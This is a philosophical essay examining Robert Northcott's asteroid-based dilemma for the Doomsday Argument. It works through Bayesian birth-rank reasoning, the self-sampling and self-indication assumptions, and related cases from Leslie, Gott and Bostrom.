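# Northcott's Dilemma for the Doomsday Argument

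## What the Doomsday Argument claims

The Doomsday Argument uses probability theory and our place in the order of all human births to conclude that humanity will probably end sooner than ordinary evidence suggests. According to *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of Nick Bostrom's *Anthropic Bias* (2002), the astrophysicist Brandon Carter thought of it first but did not publish it. The philosopher John Leslie published it in 1989 and became its main defender, notably in *The End of the World* (1996). The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott independently reached a version of it in 1993, and Darren Bradley defended it in *Four Problems about Self-Locating Belief* (2012).

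Most people who encounter the Doomsday Argument suspect that it is flawed, but few agree on the flaw. Bostrom, who also thinks the argument ultimately fails, has counted over a hundred objections, many incompatible with one another. Robert Northcott's *A Dilemma for the Doomsday Argument* (2016) adds a new one, based on an imagined asteroid.

### From an urn to a birth rank

Suppose two identical urns are in front of you. One holds ten balls, numbered 1 to 10, and the other holds a million, numbered 1 to 1,000,000. You toss a fair coin to choose an urn, draw a ball at random, and find that it is number 7. Which urn did you draw from?

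Bayes's theorem is the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. It combines the prior, which is the probability of each hypothesis before the evidence, with the likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The coin makes the prior 0.5 for each urn, and the likelihood of drawing ball 7 is 1 in 10 for the small urn and 1 in 1,000,000 for the large one. Multiplying prior by likelihood for each urn, then rescaling the two products so that they add up to 1, gives the posterior, which is the probability of each hypothesis after the evidence. The posterior for the small urn is 99.999 percent, because ball 7 was 100,000 times more likely to come from the small urn than from the large one.

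The Doomsday Argument puts people in the place of balls. In the figures that Northcott takes over from Leslie, each of us is roughly the 60 billionth human; that number is our birth rank. Take two candidates for the total number of humans who will ever live, 100 billion and 10 trillion, and give each a prior of 0.5. If every rank is equally probable, then the likelihood of having one particular rank is 1/N, where N is the total. So the ratio of the posteriors is

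(0.5 × 1/100 billion) ÷ (0.5 × 1/10 trillion) = 100.

The two hypotheses started out equally likely, but the smaller total is now a hundred times more likely than the larger, or about 99 percent against 1 percent. Northcott adds that, given likely demographic trends, a total of 100 billion would mean humanity ends in perhaps a couple of centuries. The argument also works with more than two candidate totals. Any total below 60 billion is ruled out because it is too small to include us. For any two remaining totals, the probability of the smaller relative to the larger is multiplied by the ratio of the larger total to the smaller.

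People disagree about the likelihood of 1/N, not the arithmetic, because nobody drew us from an urn. The argument gets that figure from the self-sampling assumption, the rule that you should reason as if you were a random member of all the observers who ever exist in some chosen class. Here the class is all humans, past, present and future.

Bostrom, in *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, the next chapter of *Anthropic Bias*, treats the rule purely as a prescription for certain conditional probabilities. Its defenders do not believe that a lottery assigned people their birth dates. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, compare the Monty Hall game, where a contestant may give each of three doors a probability of 1/3 of hiding the prize without supposing that anyone placed the prize at random. The rule still applies if you know a great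 deal about yourself besides your birth rank, just as a ball remains a random draw after you have read its number and examined it under a microscope.

Leslie accepts the rule because he prefers to assume that one is typical unless there is evidence to the contrary. If humanity goes on to fill the galaxy, someone alive today may be among the first 0.00001 percent of people. If humanity is about to die out, the same person is quite ordinary, because the population has grown so rapidly that a sizeable share of all the people who have ever lived are alive now.

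In a more careful defence of the self-sampling assumption, you imagine that you have forgotten your birth rank but kept all your evidence about wars, asteroids and other threats. It seems that you should then spread your credence evenly over the ranks, giving each 1/N, and update when you learn your rank. The order in which you receive evidence should not affect your final beliefs, so you should already believe what this procedure would lead you to believe. Bostrom sets out this reasoning but points out that it is unclear whether anyone can specify the required state of ignorance. Supposing that ours is one of a million intelligent species does not help, since you would still know that you were the 60 billionth member of your own, and a sceptic could refuse to spread credence evenly over ranks within the species. This defence gives some support to the self-sampling assumption, but it need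 not persuade someone who never found the urn analogy convincing.

In one sense, the Doomsday Argument's reasoning is reliable. If every human who ever lives guesses that they are not in the first tenth of all humans, nine in ten will be right. A Cro-Magnon would have guessed wrongly, but a method of probable reasoning can be sound and still mislead people in unusual positions.

### Leslie's shift and Gott's forecast

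Leslie and Gott both reason from birth rank or something like it, but they treat ordinary evidence in opposite ways, and much of the dispute over Northcott's dilemma stems from this difference.

Leslie begins with the empirical probability of each total, which is to say the probability based on ordinary evidence alone, before any doomsday reasoning. The evidence here is whatever we know about nuclear weapons, asteroids, disease, the prospects of settling space and so on. Birth rank then multiplies the odds between any two totals large enough to include us:

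new odds of N₁ against N₂ = empirical odds of N₁ against N₂ × (N₂ ÷ N₁).

In Bostrom's worked example, the totals are 200 billion and 200 trillion, and the smaller one has a probability of only 5 percent on the evidence. The factor is 1,000, which raises the 5 percent to about 98 percent. With Northcott's totals the factor is 100, so someone who starts at 1 percent for early doom ends near 50 percent, while someone who starts at one in a million ends at only about one in ten thousand. Leslie's argument therefore shifts the probability, and how alarming the result is depends on the starting probability. Leslie takes the shift as a reason to work harder at reducing the risks. The shift concerns births rather than years, so a much smaller population could last for a very long time within the same total.

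Gott's version is a free-standing forecast. If there is nothing special about the moment at which you observe something, Gott reasons, then you are equally likely to be at any point in its lifetime. For humanity, measured in births, this means that the fraction n/N is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, where n is the number of births so far. The total N is no larger than some figure Z exactly when that fraction is at least n/Z, and so

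P(N ≤ Z) = 1 − n/Z.

If n is 60 billion, there is a 95 percent probability that the total will not exceed 1.2 trillion. Gott usually gives a two-sided range, in which the future has a 95 percent probability of lasting between 1/39 and 39 times as long as the past. For humanity, that means between about 1.5 billion and 2.3 trillion more births. Gott applied the same rule to the Berlin Wall, which was eight years old when he saw it in 1969 and stood for another twenty years, well inside the range.

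Gott's formula has no term for what we know about the thing in question. In Bostrom's counterexample, a visitor to Stonehenge belongs to a gang that plans to blow it up that night, and so has excellent grounds for ignoring the monument's age. Gott later supplied a prior proportional to 1/N. Multiplying it by the likelihood of 1/N gives a posterior proportional to 1/N², and adding that up from n to Z gives back 1 − n/Z. Gott's forecast is therefore, in effect, Leslie's calculation with the same prior for every subject.

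That prior fits real cases badly. Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, compared Gott's rule with twenty years of Broadway runs. The rule gave a show that had just opened a 97.5 percent chance of closing within 156 days, but only 78 percent of shows in the records did. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, argues that both usual derivations of the rule are flawed. Leslie's version, which most philosophers now discuss, avoids the objection about missing evidence.

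The two versions can even shift a probability in opposite directions. Gott's formula gives a probability of about 1 in 60,000 that humanity ends after only a million more births, whatever the evidence. Leslie's factor favours small totals, and this total is almost the smallest possible, so the factor raises the probability above what the evidence alone gave. The argument's implications for an asteroid due in a few days therefore depend on which version is used.

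### Random among whom?

Even someone who accepts the self-sampling assumption has to choose a reference class, the group of which they consider themselves a random member. It might be *Homo sapiens*, the whole genus *Homo*, or every intelligent being in the universe. Critics object that the forecast depends on this choice, which looks arbitrary.

Leslie replies that different reference classes answer different questions. If the balls in an urn range from pink to purple, you can ask how many are red on a strict definition or on a loose one, and the calculation works for either. Likewise, you can ask about the future of two-armed humans only or include three-armed descendants. Leslie adds that if a narrow class would give an absurdly frightening result, a suitably low prior for imminent extinction will moderate it.

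Bostrom answers with a case in which the two questions have the same answer. Suppose you are convinced that people who know that Crick and Watson discovered the structure of DNA will die out exactly when humanity does, and that ordinary evidence gives this a 25 percent chance of happening before 2100. You can run the argument with all humans as your reference class or with only those who know about Crick and Watson. Whatever prior you start from, the two choices give different probabilities for the same event. I don't see how Leslie's reply, as it stands, can account for this.

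More recently, Brewer and colleagues have argued that the choice of reference class makes no difference to substantive conclusions, so long as the class is at least as large as the question requires. For example, Alice is a fraction 1/N of *Homo sapiens*, and multiplying that by the fraction of *Homo* that is *Homo sapiens* gives the fraction of *Homo* that is Alice. Widening the class from species to genus adds another unknown proportion, and Alice can run a doomsday calculation on both at once without contradiction. On this view, the class of people who know about DNA is too small for a question about all humans. The proposal would remove much of the arbitrariness, but so far Brewer and colleagues support it with worked examples and intuitive arguments and leave the formal theory for later.

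### Does existing at all count as evidence?

The other main objection is that a second shift cancels the doomsday shift. This second shift comes from the self-indication assumption, the rule that your existence favours hypotheses on which more observers exist, in proportion to their number. The rationale is that a world with more people had more chances of containing you. Dennis Dieks raised this idea against the Doomsday Argument in 1992.

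Olum shows the cancellation in two lines. Write P(N) for the empirical probability that the total is N. Taking account of the fact that you exist multiplies it by N:

P(N | you exist) ∝ N × P(N).

Taking account of your birth rank then multiplies the result by 1/N:

P(N | you exist with this rank) ∝ (1/N) × N × P(N) = P(N).

In Northcott's example, your existence shifts the odds to 100 to 1 in favour of a total of 10 trillion people, and your birth rank shifts them back by the same factor. The two possible population totals are then equally likely again, so the estimated risk of extinction depends only on the ordinary evidence.

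Olum challenges the first step with a thought experiment. God tosses a coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Using the self-sampling assumption alone, you should be 99 percent confident of heads. But if an experimenter had picked subjects at random from a large pool, being picked would favour tails, and your room number would then bring the probability of heads back to 1/2. The 99 percent figure is justified only if you were guaranteed a place however the coin landed, and it is hard to see why God would have had to create you in particular. Hansen (2023), in *Existential Bias*, finds the same unstated assumption in Bradley's defence of the Doomsday Argument.

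Bostrom replies that the self-indication assumption looks attractive only when it is cancelling the doomsday shift. In his Presumptuous Philosopher case, there is no such shift to cancel. Physicists have narrowed the search for a final theory to two candidates, which their evidence favours equally. The first implies that the universe holds a trillion trillion observers, and the second implies a trillion trillion trillion. As the physicists prepare an experiment to decide between them, a philosopher tells them not to bother, because the assumption already makes the second theory a trillion times likelier. Nobody knows their birth rank among all the observers in the cosmos, so birth rank can't offset this boost. The assumption would also make us certain, without any observation, that the universe is infinite rather than finite. Bostrom concludes that we should think of ourselves as samples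 only from the observers who actually exist, not from those who might have existed.

Olum sides with the philosopher, but with the reservation that very large universes may deserve correspondingly low priors. In *A Stranger Priority?* (2022), Carlsmith says that we should consider accepting the case's unwelcome conclusion. Matthew Adelstein gives the most recent full defence in *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* (2024), arguing that rejecting the assumption leaves no way out of the Doomsday Argument. If a more populous world was no likelier to contain you in the first place, then discovering that you are early must favour the less populous one, and nothing offsets this. Adelstein thinks the consequences of rejecting the assumption, which include confident predictions that defy known chances, are much worse than the philosopher's presumption.

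Adelstein argues that the self-sampling assumption is presumptuous too. Suppose archaeologists find strong evidence that quadrillions of prehistoric people lived, all of them much like us. A follower of the assumption would have to tell them that their data are probably wrong, since otherwise we would be improbably late in the order of human births. This objection seems fair to me, and it means that the Presumptuous Philosopher cannot by itself decide between the two assumptions. Brewer and colleagues, however, keep the factor of 1/N for birth rank, reject the extra factor of N, and regard the philosopher's conclusion as a defect that any good method should avoid. They also describe the resulting doomsday shift as mild.

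In a note, Northcott says he is neutral about the other critiques and the replies to them, and asks whether the Doomsday Argument faces a new worry even if it survives those critiques. Anyone who accepts the self-indication assumption has no shift to defend, because that assumption cancels it. Northcott's worry therefore applies to people who accept the self-sampling assumption but not the self-indication assumption, and who believe that birth rank should change the probabilities that ordinary evidence supports.

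## Northcott's asteroid case and the dilemma it creates

Northcott imagines that astronomers discover a large asteroid heading towards Earth and due in a few days. They calculate a probability of 0.5 that it will hit. They cannot be more definite because their measurements of its path are imprecise, but they rely on well-established science and no expert disputes the figure. A collision would certainly kill everyone, and there is no feasible way to prevent it.

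The empirical forecast gives a 0.5 probability that humanity lasts only until the impact, which Northcott calls Doom-Now, and a 0.5 probability that it lasts as long as it would have without the asteroid. (Strictly, Doom-Now is a little more probable than 0.5, because something else might kill everyone in the same few days.) Either the Doomsday Argument changes these probabilities or it does not, and Northcott argues that both possibilities count against it.

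### Why the probability needs to be sharp

People usually apply the Doomsday Argument to humanity's prospects over centuries, where the empirical probabilities are little better than guesses. If the argument uses our birth rank to shift such a guess, it is hard to say how badly the result conflicts with the evidence. Northcott therefore wants a case with a sharp probability, meaning one whose value we can estimate with little uncertainty. He treats the probability as an unknown quantity and represents our uncertainty about it with a density function, a curve showing how plausible each possible value is. The curve for the asteroid is a narrow spike at 0.5, so any departure from 0.5 is easy to see.

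The word "sharp" needs some care because Northcott writes that new evidence has relatively little effect on a sharp estimate, yet he also imagines that a few more hours of observation could raise the astronomers' figure to 0.75. Pearl (2013), in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?*, offers a way to separate the two ideas. Our confidence in a probability, on his account, depends on how far it would move if we learned more about the causes of the event. An ordinary coin and a coin made in a crooked gambler's basement may both have a 0.5 probability of landing heads, but we are less confident about the gambler's coin because we might discover it was loaded.

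By this measure the astronomers should have very little confidence in their 0.5, since knowing the asteroid's exact path would change it to 0 or 1. They are sure only that 0.5 is the right probability given the data they have. Northcott's argument needs only that certainty, because he is asking whether birth rank gives us a reason to depart from what the data support.

### If the argument changes the probability

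On the first horn of the dilemma, the Doomsday Argument changes the 0.5 probability of Doom-Now. Northcott thinks the argument would lower it, because Doomsday reasoning leads us to expect that humanity will last much longer than a few days. He grants that the single most likely total is the 60 billion people born so far, but the mean of the distribution is much greater. Leslie's factor favours small totals, so it seems to raise the probability instead, though Northcott's objection would apply to a change in either direction.

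The objection is that the astronomers' observations trump the doomsday adjustment. Northcott uses "trump" to mean that well-founded empirical evidence fully displaces an earlier or a priori estimate. Suppose that before the discovery one person gave humanity a one in a million chance of ending this week and another gave it one in a thousand. Both should now move all the way to 0.5, or slightly above it. This abrupt shift is consistent with Bayes's theorem, given plausible background beliefs and a starting probability other than 0 or 1.

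Northcott is sure that many people have had this worry, but the only earlier mention he found was in an unpublished paper by Brian Weatherson, who develops it differently. Several reviewers of Leslie's book had asked how an abstract probabilistic argument could influence concrete causal processes, but Northcott considers this complaint broader and less decisive.

Northcott then supposes that the astronomers do revise their figure from 0.5 to 0.75. The new estimate overrides the old one, and he asks why it should not override the doomsday adjustment too. He thinks we would surely take the astronomers' pessimistic revision more seriously than an optimistic one based on birth rank.

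Real impact estimates do replace one another in this way. The European Space Agency's figure for asteroid 2024 YR4 hitting Earth in 2032 reached 2.8 percent on 18 February 2025. A week later, according to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025), new telescope observations had reduced it to 0.001 percent, and there was no reason to average the two figures. ESA (2025) explained when the figure peaked that the earlier rise was also normal, because Earth at first fills a larger share of the region where the asteroid could be as astronomers narrow that region down.

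But a doomsday adjustment is unlike an earlier impact estimate, which astronomers can discard because the new one takes account of the same observations and more. Those observations don't include anyone's birth rank, so a defender of the Doomsday Argument can accept every revision the astronomers make and still insist on adjusting the latest figure. If birth rank multiplies the odds of Doom-Now by some factor when the astronomers' figure is 0.5, it multiplies them by the same factor when the figure is 0.75. The revision to 0.75 does not show that the astronomers have already taken birth rank into account, even though it makes the adjustment look out of place.

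Northcott's next case involves no change over time. Two large asteroids are approaching, one heading for Earth and the other for Mars, and each has a 0.5 probability of hitting its planet. A collision with Mars would presumably make little difference to humanity, so doomsday reasoning changes the probability of the Earth collision but not that of the Mars collision. We would then have to make different predictions about the two collisions even though the physical evidence for each is the same. A defender could reply that our total evidence differs, because birth rank is relevant to whether Earth survives but not to what happens to Mars. This reply is consistent, but it requires accepting that facts about human births can help us predict an asteroid's path.

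In the last variation, humanity's fate depends on a single indeterministic quantum event. The result will be Up or Down, each with a probability of 0.5, and someone has rigged things so that Up destroys Earth and Down spares it. The 0.5 follows directly from well-confirmed physical law, and better measurement can't improve on it. Northcott argues that doomsday reasoning would still lower our credence in Doom-Now, and therefore in Up. He concludes that the Doomsday Argument "requires us to believe in miracles," because our credence would then contradict a law of nature.

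"Miracles" is a strong word for this. Someone who lowers their credence in Up need not expect any law to fail, since the law allows either result. But their credence no longer matches a chance that they know. That mismatch is still a serious problem, and it describes the charge more exactly.

Leslie partly anticipated the quantum case. He held that the Doomsday Argument is weaker if the universe is indeterministic, and he mentions a weakened form that allows for this again in *Risking human extinction* (Leslie 1999). *John Leslie, The End Of The World* (Smith 1998) reports from private correspondence that Leslie put the probability of doom at 5 percent before the argument and 30 percent after it, and that indeterminism was his reason for going no higher. That shift multiplies the odds by about eight, whereas the factor of 100 from Northcott's two totals would raise 5 percent to about 84 percent.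 But as Northcott points out, Leslie still accepts some shift, and in the quantum case any shift conflicts with the known chance.

A similar example suggests that conflict with physical law is only part of what makes the quantum case uncomfortable. In *Reasoning about doom*, Schwarz imagines a device that will destroy all humans if a certain digit of a physical constant is even, and will ensure our survival on other planets for millions of years if it is odd. Nobody has been able to measure the digit. If we start with equal probabilities and then account for our early birth rank, we end up almost certain that the digit is even, which Schwarz calls seemingly unreasonable. This conclusion contradicts no physical law, because the digit already has its value and no law gives it a 0.5 chance of being even. It is still strange, because we would be learning about a physical constant by counting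 people.

### If the argument leaves the probability alone

On the second horn, a defender denies that the Doomsday Argument conflicts with the astronomers at all. Let H be Doom-Now and O the observation of the approaching asteroid. Doomsday reasoning gives H a very low prior, pr(H), and the defender then updates on O:

pr(H | O) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × pr(H).

The first term covers the case where the asteroid hits, which makes Doom-Now certain. The second covers a miss, which leaves Doom-Now as improbable as before. If the prior was 0.001, the answer is 0.5005, and if it was one in a million, the answer is even closer to 0.5. The defender therefore agrees with the astronomers even after using the doomsday prior.

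This works because the defender takes both 0.5s from the astronomers and lets doomsday reasoning affect only what happens after a miss. As Northcott notes, if the Doomsday Argument also changed the probability of a hit, both coefficients would change and the agreement would disappear. The formula shows that someone can hold a doomsday prior and accept the astronomers' figure, but not that a defender is entitled to leave that figure unchanged.

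Even if they are, Northcott thinks the Doomsday Argument loses its significance. It attracted attention because it was supposed to make us revise, by a priori reasoning, the probabilities we get from ordinary evidence. If it merely reproduces those probabilities, empirical investigation was enough all along.

It is hard to dispute that the argument would be irrelevant to the few days before the asteroid arrives, but less clear that it would be irrelevant to everything else. A defender who leaves the 0.5 alone could still claim that birth rank is evidence about how long humanity will survive if the asteroid misses, and the asteroid's path provides no evidence about that. To call the Doomsday Argument irrelevant altogether, Northcott needs to extend the result from Doom-Now to humanity's longer future.

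### Which horn does a defender face?

Northcott tries to settle this with statistics. He treats empirical evidence and doomsday reasoning as giving two independent estimates of the probability of Doom-Now, and asks how much weight each deserves. If two people estimate how often a biased coin lands heads, we should give more weight to the one who has seen more tosses or has the more reliable witness. Likewise, we should trust an opinion poll with a small sampling error over one with a large error.

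A standard way to do this is inverse-variance weighting. The variance of an estimate, which is the square of its standard deviation, measures how widely the estimate is spread around its mean. Each estimate gets a weight of 1 divided by its variance. With an empirical mean of 0.5 and a doomsday mean of 0.001,

combined estimate = (0.5/σ₁² + 0.001/σ₂²) ÷ (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²),

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the two standard deviations.

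Northcott begins by giving both estimates the same small standard deviation, 0.001. They then have equal weight, so the combined estimate is about 0.25, midway between the two means. The Doomsday Argument has halved the astronomers' figure, which puts its defender on the first horn of the dilemma.

He doubts, however, that anyone could be so certain about the doomsday estimate. The ratios between the probabilities of different totals are sharp, but the absolute probabilities depend on disputed matters such as the reference class, future population growth and whether there are other intelligent species. Leslie and later defenders have been reluctant to give precise predictions. They also agree that empirical evidence should modify the doomsday probabilities, even though that evidence is far from certain, which suggests they do not regard those probabilities as precise. Northcott concludes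 that the uncertainty of the doomsday estimate is "surely less" than that of the scientists' estimate. This must be a slip for "greater", since his reasons all support greater uncertainty and he treats the doomsday estimate as less certain in his next calculation.

In that calculation he raises the doomsday standard deviation to 0.1, a hundred times the astronomers'. The astronomers' estimate therefore gets 10,000 times the weight of the doomsday estimate, and the combined figure is 0.49995. The doomsday estimate has almost no effect, so its defender faces the second horn of the dilemma.

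Northcott calls these toy numbers, but the standard deviation is impossibly large. A probability must lie between 0 and 1, and a quantity confined to that range with a mean of 0.001 cannot have a standard deviation above about 0.032. A bell curve with Northcott's figures would have nearly half its area below zero. The mistake makes little difference to the result, since the same formula with the largest possible standard deviation gives 0.4995, still very close to the astronomers' figure.

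Northcott calls these calculations "philosophically beside the point." They are meant to show which horn a defender of the Doomsday Argument would face, and he does not think anyone should adopt the combined figure as their credence. In his view the right probability is exactly 0.5 in every version, even when the formula gives 0.25, because empirical evidence overrides the doomsday estimate however certain that estimate is. The astronomers' certainty only makes it obvious that their estimate should prevail, and is not the reason it should. The case against the first horn therefore depends on our reaction to the asteroid, Mars and quantum examples, and the weighting formula does not support it.

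### Is the weighting rule the right one?

The formula is suitable for combining separate measurements of the same thing, such as two polls of the same electorate. *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026), a handbook chapter on pooling the results of medical studies, says that the basic version is valid if all the studies estimate the same underlying effect, though the result can be interpreted without that assumption.

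Pettigrew and Weisberg give an example in *Pooling, Products, and Priors* that shows why the source of each estimate matters. You and a friend start with no idea how a coin is biased, and each of you tosses it 20 times in private. You get 5 heads and your friend gets 15. If you average your two density curves, you get two humps, one near each person's estimate. If you multiply the curves and rescale, you get a single hump at 0.5, which is what you would believe if you had seen all 40 tosses and counted 20 heads. When the curves are bell-shaped, multiplying them gives the same mean as inverse-variance weighting. Inverse-variance weighting is correct here because each curve summarises separate evidence about one coin, and the two sets of tosses are independent once we know its bias.

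In the second-horn calculation, the doomsday figure of 0.001 is the probability of Doom-Now before anyone knew about the asteroid, and 0.5 is the probability afterwards. The two estimates therefore do not come from separate sets of observations of the asteroid. Averaging them would be like averaging last month's forecast for today with the forecast of someone who can see the clouds. Multiplying the two bare probabilities would be no better. In Pettigrew and Weisberg's method, a probability of 0.5 leaves the other one unchanged, so the answer would be 0.001, as though nobody had seen the asteroid.

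A defender who follows Leslie faces a further problem. Leslie's version only multiplies the empirical odds, so it produces no estimate of its own to put into the formula. Gott's forecast could supply one, but it does not take the asteroid into account.

Suppose we are unsure of the asteroid's chance of hitting, and let m be the mean of our distribution for that chance. Ignoring other causes of extinction, our probability of Doom-Now is m. Let k be Leslie's factor, which here is the probability of our birth rank if humanity ends now, divided by its probability if humanity survives. Then

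new odds of Doom-Now = [m ÷ (1 − m)] × k.

This formula does not include the variance. If m is 0.5, a factor of 2 raises the probability to two-thirds and a factor of 1/2 lowers it to one-third, whether the 0.5 is sharp or vague. Pearl makes the related point that if you have no idea which way a suspicious coin is biased, you should bet on its next toss as if it were fair.

A follower of Leslie therefore can't take the second horn and keep the astronomers' estimate by arguing that it is very certain and the doomsday estimate is not. If the birth-rank factor applies to the asteroid at all, it changes the estimate even when we are certain that the chance is 0.5. The follower needs some other reason why birth rank should not count as evidence about an event whose chance we already know.

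## Whether birth rank can override a known chance

Northcott assumes that doomsday reasoning would lower the astronomers' 0.5. Leslie's method raises it, often by a great deal.

If the asteroid hits, about 60 billion people will ever have lived, since the million or so births in the remaining days make no real difference. Suppose that if it misses, the total will be 10 trillion. The self-sampling assumption then gives our birth rank a probability of 1 in 60 billion if the asteroid hits and 1 in 10 trillion if it misses. Starting from even odds,

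odds of a hit = (0.5 ÷ 0.5) × (10 trillion ÷ 60 billion) ≈ 167 to 1.

The probability of impact rises from 0.5 to about 0.994. If a miss would lead to a total of only 100 billion, the factor is 1.67 and the probability rises to 0.625. Someone who thinks the two totals equally likely after a miss gets 0.77. The probability rises on any view of the future, because every total that a miss allows is larger than 60 billion. But the size of the rise depends heavily on that view, so our estimate of a rock's path would depend on how many people we expect to live in the centuries after a miss.

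Under the self-indication assumption, which cancels the doomsday shift, the probability stays at 0.5.

### Why Northcott gets the opposite sign

Northcott is wrong to infer a lower probability for Doom-Now from a mean total much greater than the most likely one. In the calculation above, updating on birth rank raises the probability of Doom-Now from 0.5 to 0.994, even though the mean total after the update is about 119 billion, roughly twice the most likely total. A mean above 60 billion shows only that some probability remains on larger totals, not whether the probability of the smallest total has risen or fallen.

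Northcott's reasoning makes more sense if the Doomsday Argument is a free-standing forecast like Gott's. Gott's method gives a probability of about 0.00002 that humanity will end within the next million births, or roughly three days. By comparison, 0.5 looks far too high, and any compromise between the two would lower it. But Gott's figure is not based on any information about the asteroid.

A follower of Leslie can agree that Doom-Now was very unlikely before anyone saw the asteroid. Suppose the ordinary evidence had put the chance of extinction this week at one in a million. If the alternative was a total of 10 trillion people, birth rank would have raised the probability to about one in 6,000, which is still tiny.

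Once the sign is corrected, one of Northcott's points fails. He contrasted the astronomers' pessimistic revision to 0.75 with an optimistic one based on birth rank, but the birth-rank revision is also pessimistic and would raise the 0.75 to 0.998. His other cases still hold and, if anything, become more awkward for the Doomsday Argument. The Earth asteroid now has a probability of 0.994 and the Mars asteroid 0.5, even though the physical evidence is the same for both. In the quantum case, our credence in Up is 0.994 even though well-confirmed law makes the chance 0.5.

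No one seems to have published a reply to Northcott's paper. Lampton (2019), in *Doomsday*, lists it among works on the Doomsday Argument's strengths and weaknesses but does not discuss it. The most useful material for judging the dilemma comes from writers who discussed similar cases, several of them before Northcott.

### What the second horn takes for granted

The general rule behind the defender's sum on the second horn, 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × pr(H), is

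pr(Doom-Now) = pr(hit) × 1 + pr(miss) × pr(Doom-Now if the asteroid misses),

where every probability has to take account of all our evidence, including birth rank. Anyone who starts from the astronomers' even odds and still writes 0.5 for pr(hit) is treating our birth rank as equally probable whether the asteroid hits or misses. The self-sampling assumption says that it is 167 times more probable if the asteroid hits. With that factor included, the two coefficients are 0.994 and 0.006.

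In the defender's formula, birth rank therefore determines the small last term but does not affect the large first term. That would be justified only if birth rank were irrelevant to events whose chances we know.

### Quantum Joe and inadmissible evidence

*The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe* (Bostrom, 2001) described a conflict between birth rank and physical law fifteen years before Northcott's paper. Joe is an amateur scientist who has discovered that he is the only observer in the cosmos so far. He builds a quantum device that outputs a digit from zero to nine, each with a chance of one in ten, and connects it to a machine that will make ten thousand clones of him unless the digit is zero. If it is zero, the machine is destroyed and Joe will be the only observer who ever exists.

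Joe knows that he is the first observer. He was bound to be first if there is only one, whereas the self-sampling assumption gives him a probability of 1 in 10,001 of being first if there are clones. So

odds of zero = (0.1 × 1) ÷ (0.9 × 1/10,001) ≈ 1,100 to 1.

Joe should be about 99.9 percent confident of an outcome that he knows has a 10 percent chance. This is Northcott's quantum case with different numbers, and in both cases confidence shifts towards the outcome with fewer people.

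In another case from the same paper, a future world government learns that a series of gamma-ray bursts threatens human settlements. Astronomers give each burst a 90 percent chance of happening. The government resolves that each time a burst occurs, it will build enough space colonies to multiply the total human population. If it is certain to keep its word and the multiplier is large enough, then under the self-sampling assumption it should be confident that the bursts won't happen.

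Bostrom denies that this reasoning gives anyone paranormal powers. The government's resolution would be a sign that the bursts will not occur without causing that outcome, just as a falling barometer is a good sign of rain but does not cause it. Bostrom also imagines an intelligent outsider who does not belong to the reference class. The outsider knows every objective fact that the people involved know, but cannot think "I am one of the first", and so should believe the ordinary chances.

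Bostrom's answer to the conflict with physics turns on the Principal Principle, David Lewis's rule that your credence should equal the known objective chance unless you hold inadmissible evidence. Inadmissible evidence is information about an outcome that the chance does not reflect. If you have seen a fair coin land tails, for example, you should no longer give heads a credence of 1/2. In the version Bostrom uses,

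credence(B, given H and T) = chance(B, according to T),

where B is the outcome, H is the whole history of the world so far and T is the complete theory of chance. Joe knows all the relevant parts of H and T, so it looks as if his credence in zero should be one in ten.

But Joe also knows his own place in the order of observers. Bostrom calls this indexical information, meaning information about who, where or when you are. He argues that objective chances leave it out because they summarise objective facts about the world. This information is therefore inadmissible in Joe's case, and the Principal Principle does not apply. Joe can believe that the chance of zero is 10 percent and that the device is working normally, and still be nearly certain of zero.

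There is a good answer to the charge that the Doomsday Argument requires us to believe in miracles, at least for a single event with a 0.5 chance. Suppose we assign a probability of one in a million to the accepted law being wrong and Up being certain. Birth rank would raise that probability only to about two in a million, since the accepted law already gives Up half the time. The shift can be much larger for a long run of coincidences. If accepted physics gives a probability of one in ten billion that ten independent bursts all fail to occur, birth rank could favour a rival theory that rules the bursts out by a factor of up to ten billion. Bostrom grants in a note that a strong enough shift would overturn any confidence in current physics short of certainty.

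Bostrom describes Joe's "second-guessing of quantum physics" as deeply counterintuitive even where no law is in doubt. In the 2001 paper, he suggests that we may need a version of the self-sampling assumption that avoids such results, and that this change might undermine the Doomsday Argument. In the later book chapter, *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption*, he calls the remaining consequences repugnant enough to justify a more general theory, but he has no further argument against someone willing to accept them. He therefore rejects something close to Northcott's charge of miracles but shares much of the discomfort behind it.

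Appealing to inadmissible evidence does not help with the unmeasured digit in Schwarz's example. The digit has no known objective chance, so there is no conflict with the Principal Principle to resolve. Schwarz took the idea from Bostrom's cases and wanted an example with only two possible outcomes, since ordinary versions of the Doomsday Argument ignore most of the possible totals and much of what we know about population growth. His example removes those complications, but it is still hard to believe that the digit is almost certainly even.

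### Leslie's fair dice

Leslie does not accept results like Quantum Joe's. In his view, the Doomsday Argument works without difficulty only if there is already a fact about how long humanity will last, or the relevant part of the future is practically settled. In an indeterministic world there may be no such fact, which makes us less like balls in an urn whose contents are fixed. In *Infinitely long afterlives and the doomsday argument*, Leslie (2008) says that the argument may not support a strongly pessimistic conclusion in such a world.

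Passages from *The End of the World* suggest that, contrary to Northcott's reading, Leslie accepts no shift in probability when we know the chance. McCutcheon, in *What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?*, quotes two versions of a story in which God throws two radically indeterministic dice. You are in a small room full of people. Unless the dice land double six, God will also fill a second room with ninety thousand times as many people. Leslie says that if you have strong reasons to suspect that the dice are loaded, finding yourself in the small room suggests that they probably landed double six. But if you know for certain that they are fair, the probability is "exactly one in thirty-six". Under the self-sampling assumption with a human reference class, it would be more than 99.9 percent.

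Leslie adds that this only weakens the Doomsday Argument, because in the real world we can't be sure of the exact probability that humanity will survive for a given time. He therefore keeps the shift only for chances we don't know. In Northcott's quantum case we do know the chance, so Leslie would presumably leave Up at 0.5.

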